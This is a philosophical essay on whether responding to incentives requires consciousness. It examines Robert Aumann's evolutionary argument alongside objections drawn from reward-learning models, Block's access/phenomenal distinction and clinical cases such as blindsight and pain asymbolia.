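# Does responding to incentives require consciousness?

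## What counts as responding to an incentive, and what counts as being conscious?

An incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on what an agent does. Wages, parking fines and prison sentences are incentives, and so is the food pellet a rat gets for pressing a lever. Economists and lawyers assume that people respond to incentives, and psychologists have studied for more than a century how animals come to do so. Most of this work does not use the word "consciousness", but some theorists think it should. The game theorist Robert Aumann (2024), in *Why consciousness?*, claims that conscious emotions "enable the operation of incentives". Others add that consciousness lets an agent imagine several courses of action and compare them.

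Whether an agent with no experience at all could respond to incentives is a separate question from whether a conscious agent, such as an ordinary person, can respond to an incentive without being aware of it. Experiments on people can settle the second question but not the first, because the people in them are conscious throughout.

Much of the disagreement also arises because "respond", "conscious" and "necessary" each have several meanings, so a claim that is obvious on one reading can be false on another.

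### Four grades of response

Responding to an incentive means, at a minimum, behaving differently because a reward or penalty depends on the behaviour. Responses fall into four grades according to what has to change before the behaviour does.

The lowest level is a fixed reaction, such as a hand jerking back from a hot stove before the burning pain arrives. Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, describe this reflex as hard-wired, meaning that the whole species has it without learning it and nobody can unlearn it, though people can sometimes suppress it. Natural selection presumably favoured ancestors who pulled away, but the consequences of pulling away don't change the reflex within one lifetime. It hardly counts as a response to an incentive and serves mainly as the zero point of the scale.

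Next comes the learned habit. An animal does something, a reward follows, and the animal becomes more likely to do the same thing in the same situation. Past rewards shaped the behaviour, but the situation now triggers it whatever the outcome is currently worth. Someone who has moved house and still drives to the old address after work is acting from habit. The usual formal model is the model-free update:

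V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value that the agent has stored for an action. The reward it has just received is r, which is negative for a penalty. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how far a single experience shifts the stored value, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old V. The bracket is the gap between what the agent got and what it had come to expect. With V at 0, α at 0.2 and a reward of 10 each time, V climbs to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and creeps on towards 10. The update is "model-free" because the agent keeps one number per action and no description of what the action leads to. If the reward becomes worthless overnight, V stays where it is until the agent acts again and is disappointed. (Some theories distinguish habits from stored values, but in both cases old rewards go on driving the behaviour.)

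A goal-directed action, by contrast, changes as soon as the agent learns that the outcome has changed in value, or that the action no longer produces it. Psychologists test for this by training a rat to press a lever for sugar, then making the sugar repulsive to the rat somewhere away from the lever, and finally returning the rat to a lever that delivers nothing. A rat that presses less from the start was pressing for the sake of the sugar. A rat that presses as before was running on habit. The matching formula is the model-based value:

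Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)

The present situation is s, the action being considered is a, and s′ is a situation that might follow. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that s′ follows if the agent does a in s, and V(s′) is the value of s′. Σ means "add up over every s′ that might follow", and the total, Q(s,a), is the value of doing a in s. V is now the value of an outcome, whereas in the model-free update it was the value of the action itself. If sugar becomes less valuable, the value of pressing therefore falls without any further presses.

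The highest grade is a response to an offer or threat that someone has only announced. For example, a town puts up a notice that littering will cost 500 from Monday, and there is less litter that day, although nobody in the town has ever paid the fine. The calculation can be the same as in goal-directed action, but the numbers come from a different source. The rat had tasted the sugar and pressed the lever, while the townspeople took both the probability and the penalty from a sentence, and had to believe that the town meant it. Contracts and criminal statutes mostly work this way. An argument that an animal must feel an outcome to learn its value could therefore hold for the rat without applying to the townspeople's response to the notice.

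Neither formula has a term for feeling. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022) observe in *Consciousness matters* that most models of decision-making treat value as a number on a common scale, "subjective" only in that it differs from one person to the next. The dispute is about whether a feeling has to underlie that number in a real agent.

### The parking meter and the spreadsheet

Suppose a parking meter costs 4, the fine for not paying is 50, and a driver who does not pay has a 10% chance of being caught. Paying has a value of −4, and not paying has an expected value of 0.10 × (−50) + 0.90 × 0 = −5, so a driver who cares only about the average cost pays. If the chance of being caught drops to 5%, not paying costs 2.50 on average, and the driver stops paying. The driver switches at 8%, where the expected fine equals the price of the meter.

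How the driver makes the switch depends on the grade of response. If the council announces the lower rate and she believes it, she can stop paying that day. A driver with only stored values, −4 for paying and −5 for not paying, will pay. As long as she does, she gets no experience of not paying, so the −5 never changes and the new rate doesn't affect her. She has to skip the meter now and then to learn anything. With α at 0.1, one skipped payment without a fine raises the stored value from −5 to −4.5, a second raises it to −4.05, and a third raises it to about −3.65, which is above −4, so she stops paying. One fine then lowers it to about −8.3, and she starts paying again. Three skips in a row without a fine have a probability of 73% at the old rate and 86% at the new one, so in the short run her behaviour depends more on luck than on the council's policy.

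A spreadsheet can apply the announced-threat driver's rule with three input cells and a line of arithmetic. It returns "pay" when 10% is entered and "do not pay" when 5% is entered. Few people would say that the fine deters the spreadsheet, which raises the question of what more "responding to the incentive" could mean.

The spreadsheet has nothing at stake, since the 50 is only a figure that somebody typed in. This is a better answer than saying that the spreadsheet does nothing, because connecting it to a car's payment system would make it move money. Moncoucy and colleagues make much the same point about stakes for thermostats and simple reinforcement learners, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to raise a total reward. They argue that such a program may maximise its total, but the values matter only through the responses they trigger. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry go further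 and argue that having a stake depends on feeling, because without experience there is nobody for whom the reward means anything.

One of their own examples gives reason to question that last step. They describe a slug, which they presume is not conscious, that learns to tell edible foods from poisonous ones. Poison is bad for the slug whether or not it feels anything. So a penalty can be bad for an agent and change its behavior without the agent feeling it as bad. Perhaps the slug has the wrong sort of stake in the outcome, but that claim needs an argument.

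One could also count only felt penalties as incentives. Responding to incentives would then require consciousness by definition, but we would have learned nothing about why people or rats change their behaviour. It is more useful to define responsiveness by what an agent does, then ask whether doing it required feeling. By that definition, the spreadsheet in the car does respond to the fine, in a minimal sense. Anyone who finds this absurd has to say what the spreadsheet lacks and what difference that makes.

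### Experience and access

In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1994) called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and separated two things that the word covers. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to taste honey or have a toothache. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for use in reasoning, the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight because he wants chimpanzees to qualify.

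Block describes cases in which experience and access might occur without each other. In one, you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's account, you experienced the noise all along, but it became available to your reasoning only at noon. The opposite case starts from blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly, when pressed, whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge arrives in his thoughts without any visual experience. This "super-blindsight" would be access without experience, though as far as Block could tell, no such patient exists.

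The psychologist Tony Marcel remarked that a thirsty patient with real blindsight would not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of his visual field. (Block calls this poetic licence, since such patients probably could not make out a glass.) The patient lacks both experience of the glass and access to information about it, and the lack of access is enough to explain why he doesn't respond to the incentive. Block argues that people who conclude from such cases that experience lets us use information in action are crediting experience with the obvious function of access. He allows that the missing experience might cause the missing access, but that hypothesis needs testing, and the patient's failure to reach for the glass is no evidence for it.

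Not everyone accepts that these are two types of consciousness. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, argue that a state is conscious only if its content is of a kind that can be experienced and the system accesses that content. On their view, hearing the drill was an unconscious state until noon. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, write more cautiously that the distinction is conceptual, and that experience and access may turn out to be two aspects of one biological phenomenon.

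If either is right, Block's cases of one without the other are much less convincing as descriptions of real people. But the question about incentives remains open, because Mudrik and colleagues accept that the functions of consciousness might depend entirely on access, and that a machine might therefore perform them without experiencing anything. So evidence that people need access to an incentive before they can respond to it would not by itself show that they need to feel anything.

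### Three ways of being unconscious

In ordinary speech, people use "unconscious" for a person under anaesthetic, a commuter who misses a word flashed on a screen and a pocket calculator, though the three have little else in common.

In *Consciousness and its function*, the philosopher David Rosenthal (2008) distinguishes conscious creatures from conscious states. A creature is conscious if it is awake and responsive to its surroundings, but even a wide-awake creature has many thoughts, desires and perceptions that are not conscious. Being awake is plainly useful, and Rosenthal warns against inferring from this that it is useful for any particular state to be conscious. He adds that a conscious state has effects it would have had even if it were not conscious. A desire for coffee sends someone to the kitchen, and it takes a further argument to show that the desire had to be conscious to do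 so.

An agent without any experience differs from both the sleeper and the commuter. It may be active and competent. A warehouse robot may be such an agent. Philosophers imagine an extreme version, the zombie, which is physically and behaviourally identical to a person but has no experience.

Sleepers are poor stand-ins for agents of this kind because many are having experiences. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* describes a test in which researchers send a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the electrical response at the scalp. In people who are awake, or dreaming in rapid-eye-movement sleep or under ketamine, the response lasts long, spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep non-REM sleep it is brief, local and stereotyped. A dreamer ignores the parking meter despite having experiences, and a deep sleeper ignores it too but has also lost most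 of the perception and control of movement that any response would require, so neither case shows what experience itself contributes.

The commuter who misses a single word is more useful to an experimenter because everything else about her stays the same. If a reward that she cannot report still changes her behaviour, people do not need to be aware of an incentive to respond to it, though her wakefulness and her other experiences might still have been necessary. If the reward has no effect, the experimenter faces Block's problem again, because the commuter may have lacked access to the reward as well as experience of it.

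### Three senses of "necessary"

*Functions of consciousness* (Niikawa, Miyahara and colleagues, 2022) sorts theories of what consciousness does partly by whether they concern necessity or sufficiency. For incentives, the question is whether consciousness is necessary, since a paralysed patient who feels a great deal but cannot act on it shows that consciousness is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary has at least three versions, which differ in strength.

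Consciousness might be logically necessary for responding to incentives, so that an agent that responds to them without feeling anything would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. This claim has to be tested with definitions and thought experiments rather than laboratory evidence, and a single coherent description of such an agent would refute it.

A weaker claim is that the laws of nature rule out agents that respond to incentives without being conscious. A thought experiment proves little against this claim, but one real machine that responded to incentives and felt nothing would refute it. Showing that the machine feels nothing is difficult, because it requires a theory of consciousness that both sides accept. Functionalists, for instance, hold that anything that performs the same functions as a brain is conscious, so they would deny that a machine with all of a person's responses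 could lack experience.

The weakest of the three claims is that animals, as they happened to evolve, cannot respond to incentives without experience. Moncoucy and colleagues concede that the abilities they tie to experience could exist without it, but they regard this as a merely logical possibility or as something that would have needed a different evolutionary history. An unfeeling animal that responded to incentives would refute all three claims, at least for the grade of response it showed, whereas an unfeeling machine that did so would not refute the claim about animals.

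Consciousness could still have effects even though the stronger claims fail. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry distinguish the view that any intelligent activity could also happen without consciousness from epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness exists but has no effects. Block gives the example of a computer that runs on water pressure. Draining the water would stop the computer, so the water has an effect even though other computers run on electricity. Similarly, feeling could be how animals do something that machines do by other means.

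Evaluating the claim about animals requires comparing which species respond to incentives, at which grade, and which of them feel anything. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, points to two obstacles. First, selection may have favoured valence, the goodness or badness of a state, and produced consciousness as a by-product. Every animal that responds to rewards might then be conscious even if consciousness does not contribute to the response. Second, researchers have no agreed way to measure consciousness in other species. Some propose open-ended learning by association as the marker. But much of that learning is learning from reward and punishment, so a researcher who uses it to identify conscious animals cannot then claim to have discovered that animals that learn from rewards are conscious.

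## Why does Robert Aumann think incentives need consciousness?

Robert Aumann won the 2005 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for his work in game theory, the mathematical study of how agents act when their results depend on what others do. In a discussion paper titled *Consciousness*, Aumann (2005) argued that people eat, have children and tend their injuries because they feel hunger, desire and pain, and that consciousness evolved because it makes this possible.

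Aumann gave a lecture on the idea, "Mechanism Design Design: Why Consciousness Evolved", on 23 August 2017 at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, a yearly gathering of prizewinners and young scientists. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules under which people who pursue their own interests produce the result the designer wants. In his abstract (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, 2017), Aumann suggests that evolution made such rules possible when it "designed" consciousness, because consciousness lets incentives operate.

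Aumann uses "consciousness" to mean, first, the ability to experience. A machine can detect smells, record sounds and win at chess, but presumably it experiences none of this. He also includes thought, which includes intention, and volition, which means choosing to do something and doing it. He borrows the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between how a thing works and why an organism has it. His argument is about why people have consciousness, and he says he has almost nothing to offer on how it works.

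### Splitting a task into motivated steps

The 2005 paper's central idea is decoupling, which means splitting a difficult task into several easier ones, often with the help of a "driving force" that gets the easier ones done. For example, hardly anyone can tear a Manhattan telephone book in two, but most people could do it by separating the book into thin sections and tearing each one.

Prices do something similar for an economy. Suppose twenty people bring goods to a market and swap them directly. Aumann counts the outcome as optimal if no group of traders could have done better by trading only among themselves. But twenty people can form more than a million groups, and each trader needs to know something about what the others want. Once the market has prices, each trader only has to sell what he brought and spend the proceeds on whatever he likes best. Each trader's wish to get what he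 prefers drives the process, and if the prices are right, supply matches demand for every good and the outcome is optimal, although nobody planned it.

Fair division works the same way on a smaller scale. Two children who want to share a cake equally could measure it, or one could cut and the other choose. If the child who cuts divides it 60–40, she can expect to get the 40, so she cuts as evenly as she can.

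A chess player spreads the task over time instead of over people. No player can plan a whole game in advance. If each side had 30 legal moves at every turn, there would be 810,000 ways to play the next four turns, and the number of ways to play eighty turns would have 119 digits. So players look a few moves ahead and evaluate the positions they could reach. Aumann gives 8 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Giving up a bishop for a rook is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, which is better than winning a pawn. But if the player looks further ahead and sees that the opponent can then take the queen, the exchange is worth 2 − 8 = −6, and winning the pawn is better. The desire to win drives the whole game, but the immediate aim at each move is to maximise the valuation. Aumann notes that human players do this roughly, while chess programs basically do it with precise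 numbers.

### From an empty stomach to the supermarket

Aumann thinks that consciousness decouples the tasks of staying alive. He divides feeding into what happens before food enters the mouth and what happens afterwards. Digestion is complicated, but it is hard-wired and works on much the same materials in the same way every day. Getting food to the mouth is far less predictable. Someone has to choose the food, buy it, carry it home, store it and cook it. She needs a refrigerator, a stove and pans. She also needs a job to pay for everything, and the job takes skills, including social ones. If the shop has no eggs, she has to think of another dinner.

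Aumann concedes that nature could have automated part of eating. A gauge could tell the brain that the stomach is empty, the eye could identify food, and the hand could carry it to the mouth. But he thinks it unlikely that shopping, cooking and earning a living could all work that way. In his view, people do these things because they feel hunger and enjoy food. By hunger he means the discomfort that usually goes with an empty stomach. The empty stomach "by itself will not prompt us to eat", and only a conscious being can feel the discomfort.

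The hunger comes from experience and corresponds to the desire to win at chess. Thought turns it into small tasks, each with its own goal, such as baking a cake or getting through the checkout queue, and volition carries them out.

He explains sex the same way. People mostly have sex because they enjoy it, whether or not they want children. Conception and pregnancy then proceed on their own, and after the birth, parental love motivates years of varied work. His third case is pain, which motivates people to see a doctor and to keep going back when one treatment is not enough.

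All three motives can misfire. Enjoyment of food leads people to overeat, and some survivors of the concentration camps died from eating too much after long starvation. The sex drive leads to much activity that cannot produce children. A patient may give up a treatment that hurts more than she can bear. These cases show that people pursue something that tends to accompany nutrition, offspring or health, rather than those things themselves. They do not show that people have to feel it, because a thermostat next to a radiator also misfires, since it controls the temperature at its sensor and not in the room.

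### The later versions and the case of driving

Aumann's claim became broader over the years. In 2005 he tied consciousness mainly to complex, non-repetitive tasks. In the 2021 version he wrote that emotions drive everything people do "that is not recurrent". By 2024 he excepted only automatic tasks such as breathing, and he laid out his reasoning in three steps. He argued that people act because they want to, and that desire is an emotion. They want to act because they expect a positive emotion to follow, such as pleasure, comfort or fulfilment. To feel that emotion, they must consciously perceive the world around them.

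Each step is open to question. Rosenthal's point about the desire for coffee applies here, since "she did it because she wanted to" does not settle whether she felt the wanting. People also act for results they will never enjoy, as when a father buys life insurance. Aumann could answer that the father enjoys peace of mind now. That is often true, but if some present comfort can always explain an action, it is hard to see what behaviour would count against the theory.

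Driving is an obvious problem for the broader claim, because experienced drivers steer and brake with hardly a thought. Aumann grants that most driving is nonconscious, but replies that the driver consciously undertakes each journey for some reason, and that conscious emotions played a part while she was learning to drive and for some time afterwards. In terms of the model-free update, feelings would have helped to set the stored values, which would now guide her without those feelings.

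This is a reasonable account of habit, but it makes the claim much weaker. A driver could slow down near a speed camera because she once feared a fine, even if she feels no fear that day. The account also makes the theory hard to test on adults, since they were conscious when they formed almost all their habits. A clear counterexample would need a person who learned from a reward without ever being aware of it. Even that wouldn't show what an agent with no conscious experience could do.

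### The argument, premise by premise

Aumann does not number his premises, but the argument can run as follows:

1. Staying alive and raising children involve long tasks that vary too much for any fixed routine.
2. People can manage such tasks only by splitting them into steps, with something to motivate each step.
3. The motivation has to come from a flexible signal, one that can favour any action that serves the goal.
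4. People must feel this signal, as hunger, pleasure or pain.
5. Only a conscious being can feel anything.
6. So people need consciousness to respond to incentives in such tasks, and it evolved because it met that need.

Shopping and earning a living are clearly too varied for a fixed routine, as premise 1 requires. But Aumann treats "hard-wired" and "without consciousness" as equivalent. His main examples don't separate the two, since digestion is both hard-wired and unconscious, while shopping is neither. Habits do separate them, because an animal has to learn a habit but may then perform it without attention. So behavior that is not hard-wired need not be conscious at every moment, and showing that it must have been conscious at some point requires a further argument.

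The claim that such tasks need to be split into steps is also plausible, but each step does not need its own pleasure. Few people enjoy standing in a checkout queue, but they do it because it leads to dinner. The model-based formula captures this by giving an action the value of what it is likely to lead to. Aumann seems to agree, since he says that hunger drives every step. One source of value and a way of working out what leads to it would then be enough.

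Psychology gives good support to premise 3, the need for a flexible signal. *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion* contrasts habit with an emotional route to action, in which the brain evaluates a stimulus as a reward or punishment. The stimulus then becomes a goal, and the person can take any action that obtains or avoids it. A person can learn in a single trial that a stimulus goes with a reward. Shopping requires this kind of flexibility. But the contrast is about what the signal does, and it could do this whether or not anyone felt it.

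The argument's next step, from the need for a flexible signal to the need to feel it, is its weakest. Aumann's chess program already has such a signal. Its valuation can favour any legal move, adapts to new positions, and breaks an unmanageable task into small ones. He calls maximising this valuation the driving force at each move, yet he does not think that a chess program feels anything. He also lists evolution as an example, describing it as a decoupled way of creating the living world with survival of the fittest as its driving force, but that force works without anyone having to feel it.

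Two points count in Aumann's favour. Chess has fixed rules and a small set of moves, whereas a shopper may have to deal with a strike, a new currency or an insulted neighbour. And people who wanted to win wrote the chess program's valuation, so one could trace its driving force back to their feelings, much as Aumann traces a driver's habits back to her lessons. But natural selection, which has no feelings, could also give an animal a valuation that ranks food above stones.

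A remark early in the 2005 paper makes the difficulty worse. However complex an organism's behaviour is, Aumann writes, someone could conceivably program a computer to mimic it. To mimic a shopper properly, the computer would have to buy less when prices rose and work longer when overtime paid more. Judged by what it does, it would respond to incentives. A functionalist could say that such a computer would be conscious. Aumann cannot, because he finds it evident that no combination of silicon chips and wires could experience anything as he does. His own commitments therefore allow for an agent that responds to incentives and feels nothing. (Whether any present-day machine comes close is a further question.)

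The step probably seems natural because "hunger" can mean either a feeling or whatever makes people look for food. In the first sense, only a conscious being can be hungry, so premise 5 is true by definition. In the second sense, an empty stomach is not enough, since something in the brain has to respond to it. *Conscious and unconscious processes in vision and homeostasis* traces hunger to the activity of a group of brain cells called AgRP neurons, and describes a feeling as the conscious form of some of the unconscious processes involved. Other parts of the body's response to a lack of food, such as burning less energy, never become conscious, as Aumann would expect of an automatic process. But when people shop and cook, the neural activity and the feeling normally occur together, so watching hungry people shop cannot show which of the two makes them do it.

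### An objection from two economists

Published replies that name Aumann are hard to find. The closest is *Why Are We Conscious?* (2025), in which the economists Bidner and Francois reject his type of explanation without citing him, and write that economics has no existing work on consciousness. They consider the common view that people need pain to pull a hand out of a fire, pleasure to pursue calories and sex, and fear to run from a lion. They answer that earlier brain activity produces each feeling and could have produced the useful behaviour directly. They also quote the neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund, who asks in *The Mind-Evolution Problem* (2018) how feelings can cause behaviour that unconscious circuits already cause in full.

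The fire example is easier to object to than anything in Aumann's paper, because pulling the hand back is only a reflex, while Aumann's patient is arranging treatment over several weeks. The objection also assumes that the feeling is something added to the brain activity. If the feeling is itself part of that activity, evolution could not have kept the activity without the feeling. And a feeling that was caused by something earlier can still have effects, just as an engine moves a car even though fuel makes the engine turn.

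Bidner and Francois also cite experiments in which the brain activity behind an action begins before the person is conscious of it. These results challenge the view that a conscious decision starts each movement. They matter less for hunger, because a person usually feels hungry well before setting out for the shop.

They do challenge the weak step in Aumann's argument by asking what experience adds. They write that whatever mental machinery improves a plan would seem to work as well without experience, which counts against the proposal that people need consciousness to deliberate over a plan. The question of what experience adds also applies to hunger. They point to self-driving cars as machines that do complicated work although nobody programmed experience into them. They also list bodily functions that run without consciousness, such as the control of salt levels and heart rate, but these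 are the repetitive processes that Aumann had already set aside.

### The best reply open to Aumann

Aumann's best reply is that he was explaining how evolution solved the problem, not claiming that no other solution was possible. Birds fly by flapping their wings, even though aircraft can fly without doing so. Similarly, people pursue goals through hunger and pleasure, even if a chess program could pursue one without feeling anything. On this reading, consciousness is necessary only in the weakest of the three senses.

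His texts give the reply some support. In the 2005 paper he answers Mayr's "why" question, which is about function, and the 2024 article uses the phrase "adaptive function" of consciousness. In *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour*, Aumann (2025) argues similarly that rules of thumb usually work well but may fail in contrived situations, because evolution works in natural ones. The reply also removes a tension in the 2005 paper, where he says that consciousness has no known outward sign that anyone could verify. Natural selection can favour a trait only through its effects, so it may seem odd for consciousness to have a function but no such sign. Both can be true if feeling changes what animals do and other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

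But anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that responding to incentives requires experience, or suggest that mechanism design as such depends on consciousness. An economist could design an auction for bidders who feel nothing, as long as they reliably preferred to pay less.

It also turns the argument into a historical hypothesis that needs evidence. Flanagan and Polger, in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, defend the view that any intelligent activity could in principle take place without consciousness, and they think this makes it more pressing to explain why consciousness evolved. So Aumann's question still needs an answer even if his critics are right about what is possible. Moncoucy and colleagues give an answer close to his, proposing that evolution probably selected pleasant and unpleasant feelings because these indicate what is good or bad for the organism, and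 that more flexible kinds of learning and choice then came to use them. Neither Aumann's proposal nor theirs by itself rules out the possibility, raised by Mikhalevich, that the feeling is a by-product.

To show that incentives need consciousness, one would have to say what a feeling does that the signal alone does not. *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* (2021) notes that a suitable reward function seems to leave no role for feelings, then proposes one for pain. Several "actors" within the learning system bid for control of behaviour, and pain reflects the penalties the system imposes on them for bidding, which discourage them from exaggerating their claims. This is rather like Aumann's market inside the head, with pain as the price. But a programmer could impose the penalties as plain numbers, so the proposal still has to explain why they are felt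 as pain.

Bidner and Francois offer a rival account of how consciousness evolved, in which feelings do not drive the behaviour they accompany. In their model, people produce in pairs, and everyone does better with a cooperative partner. Cooperators and cheats have different inner lives. Nobody can observe these directly, so people choose partners by what they say about how things feel to them. A cheat has to learn what a cooperator's inner life is like before he can fake it, and a richer one takes more effort to fake. If a cooperative partner would bring him 10 more units of benefit than another cheat would, and faking takes effort equal to 4 units, he fakes only when his chance of getting a cooperator is above 40%. Consciousness evolves, under fairly narrow conditions, when it helps cooperators find each other often enough to make up for the biological resources it uses.

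The cheat's calculation is a response to an incentive, and his feelings play no part in it in the model. But this is an assumption of the model, not evidence that people work this way. Bidner and Francois treat the agents of standard economic models as "utility-maximizing algorithms", a picture that Aumann thinks leaves out what makes people act.

The two histories imply different things about which animals are conscious. Bidner and Francois expect consciousness only in social species that cooperate with non-relatives and have some means of communication. On Aumann's account, a solitary animal that has to improvise to find food would benefit just as much from feeling hungry as a social one. Good evidence of experience in a solitary species would therefore count against Bidner and Francois and fit Aumann's view, but it would not show that the animal's feelings make it look for food.

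## Does a reward have to be felt before an agent can care about it?

A feeling might add to a plain reward signal by making the reward matter to the agent. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry defend this view, proposing that every experience has intrinsic value for whoever has it and that people act mostly to have some experiences and avoid others.

Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, unlike money, which is worth having only for what it buys. A drip and a hospital meal can supply the same nutrients, but tasting and chewing even a bad meal seem to have a value that the drip lacks. A drinker may love one wine and dislike another with the same calories. BASE jumpers, who parachute from cliffs and buildings, accept a real risk of death for a thrill. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry argue that such behaviour makes sense only if the thrill is itself a reward.

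Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert. Someone offers you a large reward for becoming a zombie. You would go on talking and working exactly as you do now, but you would feel nothing. They expect most people to refuse, except perhaps to save a loved one or cure cancer, and to prefer even a mildly unpleasant life to a life without feeling. Their prediction rests on intuition rather than survey results, but it is probably right.

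Siewert's offer makes sense only if the zombie would carry on as before. Yet later in the same article they write that zombies "completely lack the motivation to do anything at all". A zombie like that would not get up for work, so it cannot be the one in the offer. If the zombie does go to work, and works longer when overtime pays more, then something other than feeling makes it do so.

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry limit their claim to caring; they don't say that all valuation is conscious. A bacterium moves towards food without caring about it. They also accept that most models of reward-based choice describe behaviour successfully without including experience. Their claim is therefore relevant to incentives only if caring changes what the agent does.

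Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry offer one clinical case as evidence that a reward has to be felt. A patient known as TN was blind after damage to the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain, yet he could walk down a long corridor and avoid the obstacles in it. Even after learning that he could do this, he needed a guide in everyday life. They conclude that without visual experience he was not willing to find his own way. But a man who cannot tell where the obstacles are, and only learns afterwards that he avoided them, has good reason to want a guide. As with Marcel's thirsty patient, a lack of access to the information explains the behaviour just as well as a lack of experience.

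### From a signal of fitness to a goal

No animal can observe its own fitness, meaning the contribution it is likely to make to the next generation's genes. Moncoucy and colleagues propose that feelings evolved as a rough substitute for this information. Thirst, for example, becomes more unpleasant the longer an animal goes without water. The unpleasantness carries information about the state of the body and pushes the animal to drink. They argue that feelings must have evolved together with "consumer systems" that use them to control behaviour, because a signal is useless unless something responds to it. On their view, a signal doesn't feel like anything until such systems use it.

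These systems then came to use feelings for more flexible control. An animal can escape something painful by responding to the pain it has now. To avoid it next week, the animal has to recognise it, remember it and anticipate the pain. An animal with these abilities can also accept something unpleasant in exchange for something better, as rats do when they put up with cold to reach tastier food.

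Finally, feelings become goals in themselves. Sweetness once led people's ancestors to scarce energy. Now that sugar is everywhere, people pursue sweetness until it damages their health. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the economic principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The argument depends on the third step, because its proponents accept an objection to the first two. An unconscious system could in principle signal what is good or bad for the organism and use the signal to control behaviour, so neither of those steps gives experience a role of its own. They think the third does, because someone who pursues a pleasant experience wants the feeling, not the stimulation of certain opioid receptors in her brain.

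The sugar example is too weak to support this, because an agent that feels nothing can also pursue a stand-in for what it needs, as the thermostat next to the radiator does. Suppose an agent learns by the model-free update and receives a reward of 10 whenever a sensor detects sweetness. Its stored values for honey and a calorie-free sweetener will both climb towards 10. If the sweetener is easier to get, the agent will choose it and starve.

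BASE jumpers are a better case, because they would say that they want the experience itself, and a sensor reading of "thrill" would not satisfy them. This counts against epiphenomenalism, because if experience had no effects, it would be hard to explain how people came to want it and talk about it. But what a person wants can differ from what causes her to act on that want. A conservationist may donate because she wants snow leopards to survive, though no snow leopard is involved in her decision. Similarly, someone could want a feeling while an unconscious process ranks it above the alternatives. So the third step supports the claim that some human incentives are experiences, but it doesn't show that an agent needs experience to respond to other incentives, such as food.

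Unpleasant experiences are also hard to explain under the original hypothesis, and Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry concede that it doesn't give chronic pain a satisfactory function. The signalling account explains chronic pain somewhat better, since a rough signal will sometimes misfire, though a false alarm that lasts for years does a lot of harm.

### A common scale for unlike things

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry suggest that experience acts as a mental currency that lets people compare very different options. Most people can easily say whether they would rather walk with friends or read at home tonight, though the two activities have little in common. On this view, they can choose because each option has some value for them on a single scale. Valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, would supply that scale.

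The rat in the cold illustrates how such a scale works. Suppose the tasty food is worth 5 units to the rat, the plain food in its warm nest is worth 1, and the cold subtracts 3. Going out is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than 1, so the rat goes. If the temperature drops and the cold subtracts 4.5, going out is worth only 0.5, so the rat stays in. The subtraction works only if cold and taste are measured in the same units. An agent could instead have a separate rule for each pair of outcomes, but ten outcomes would require 45 rules, and those rules would not cover combinations of outcomes or a food the agent had never encountered.

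A common scale is therefore useful, but the agent may not have to feel it. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry cite a brain-imaging study by Lebreton and colleagues (2009), in which people looked at faces, houses and paintings. Their brains assigned a preference value to each picture even when the task was to judge its age. This is good evidence that valuation is automatic, but the participants saw the pictures consciously, so the study cannot show whether the valuation depended on that experience. Researchers also disagree about whether the brain uses a single scale, and some model value as a distance in a space with many dimensions.

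People use money to compare shoes with train tickets, although Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry themselves say that money has no intrinsic value. So the units of a comparison don't have to be valuable themselves. One could reply that prices exist only because people already want shoes and journeys, so something other than money has to matter to them. That is plausible, but it is an argument that feeling determines how much each option is worth, rather than that it provides the scale for comparing them.

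### Pain that patients do not mind

A reflex pulls the hand off a hot stove before the pain begins. Moncoucy and colleagues argue that the pain is still needed afterwards, because with the reflex alone, people could not learn why they should keep away from the stove and would not care about the burn. As evidence, they cite people who can sense an injury but do not care about it.

Patients with pain asymbolia can tell a sharp stimulus from a dull one, but pain doesn't distress them. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30. Schilder and Stengel described one in 1928, and Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, quotes their description of a woman who barely reacted when the examiners pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects, and who never tried to get away.

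Gerrans also describes six later patients who did not pull back from painful stimuli or react to threatening gestures. Five of them also ignored verbal threats, and the patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Surgeons have produced a similar effect with cingulotomy, an operation that destroys part of the anterior cingulate cortex, usually to relieve severe chronic pain. Afterwards, patients tend to report that they can still locate the pain but no longer mind it.

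These cases are good evidence that detecting an injury is not enough to make someone avoid it, but they don't show that the unpleasant feeling normally causes the avoidance. The damage may have removed a process that evaluates injuries as bad, and both the unpleasantness and the avoidance may depend on that process. Similarly, cutting the power to a lift stops the lift and turns off the light in its button, even though the light doesn't move the lift. Fitch and colleagues are right that if learned avoidance depends on the painfulness of pain, a zombie without that feeling would not learn to avoid things as people do. But asymbolia doesn't establish that learned avoidance depends on that feeling.

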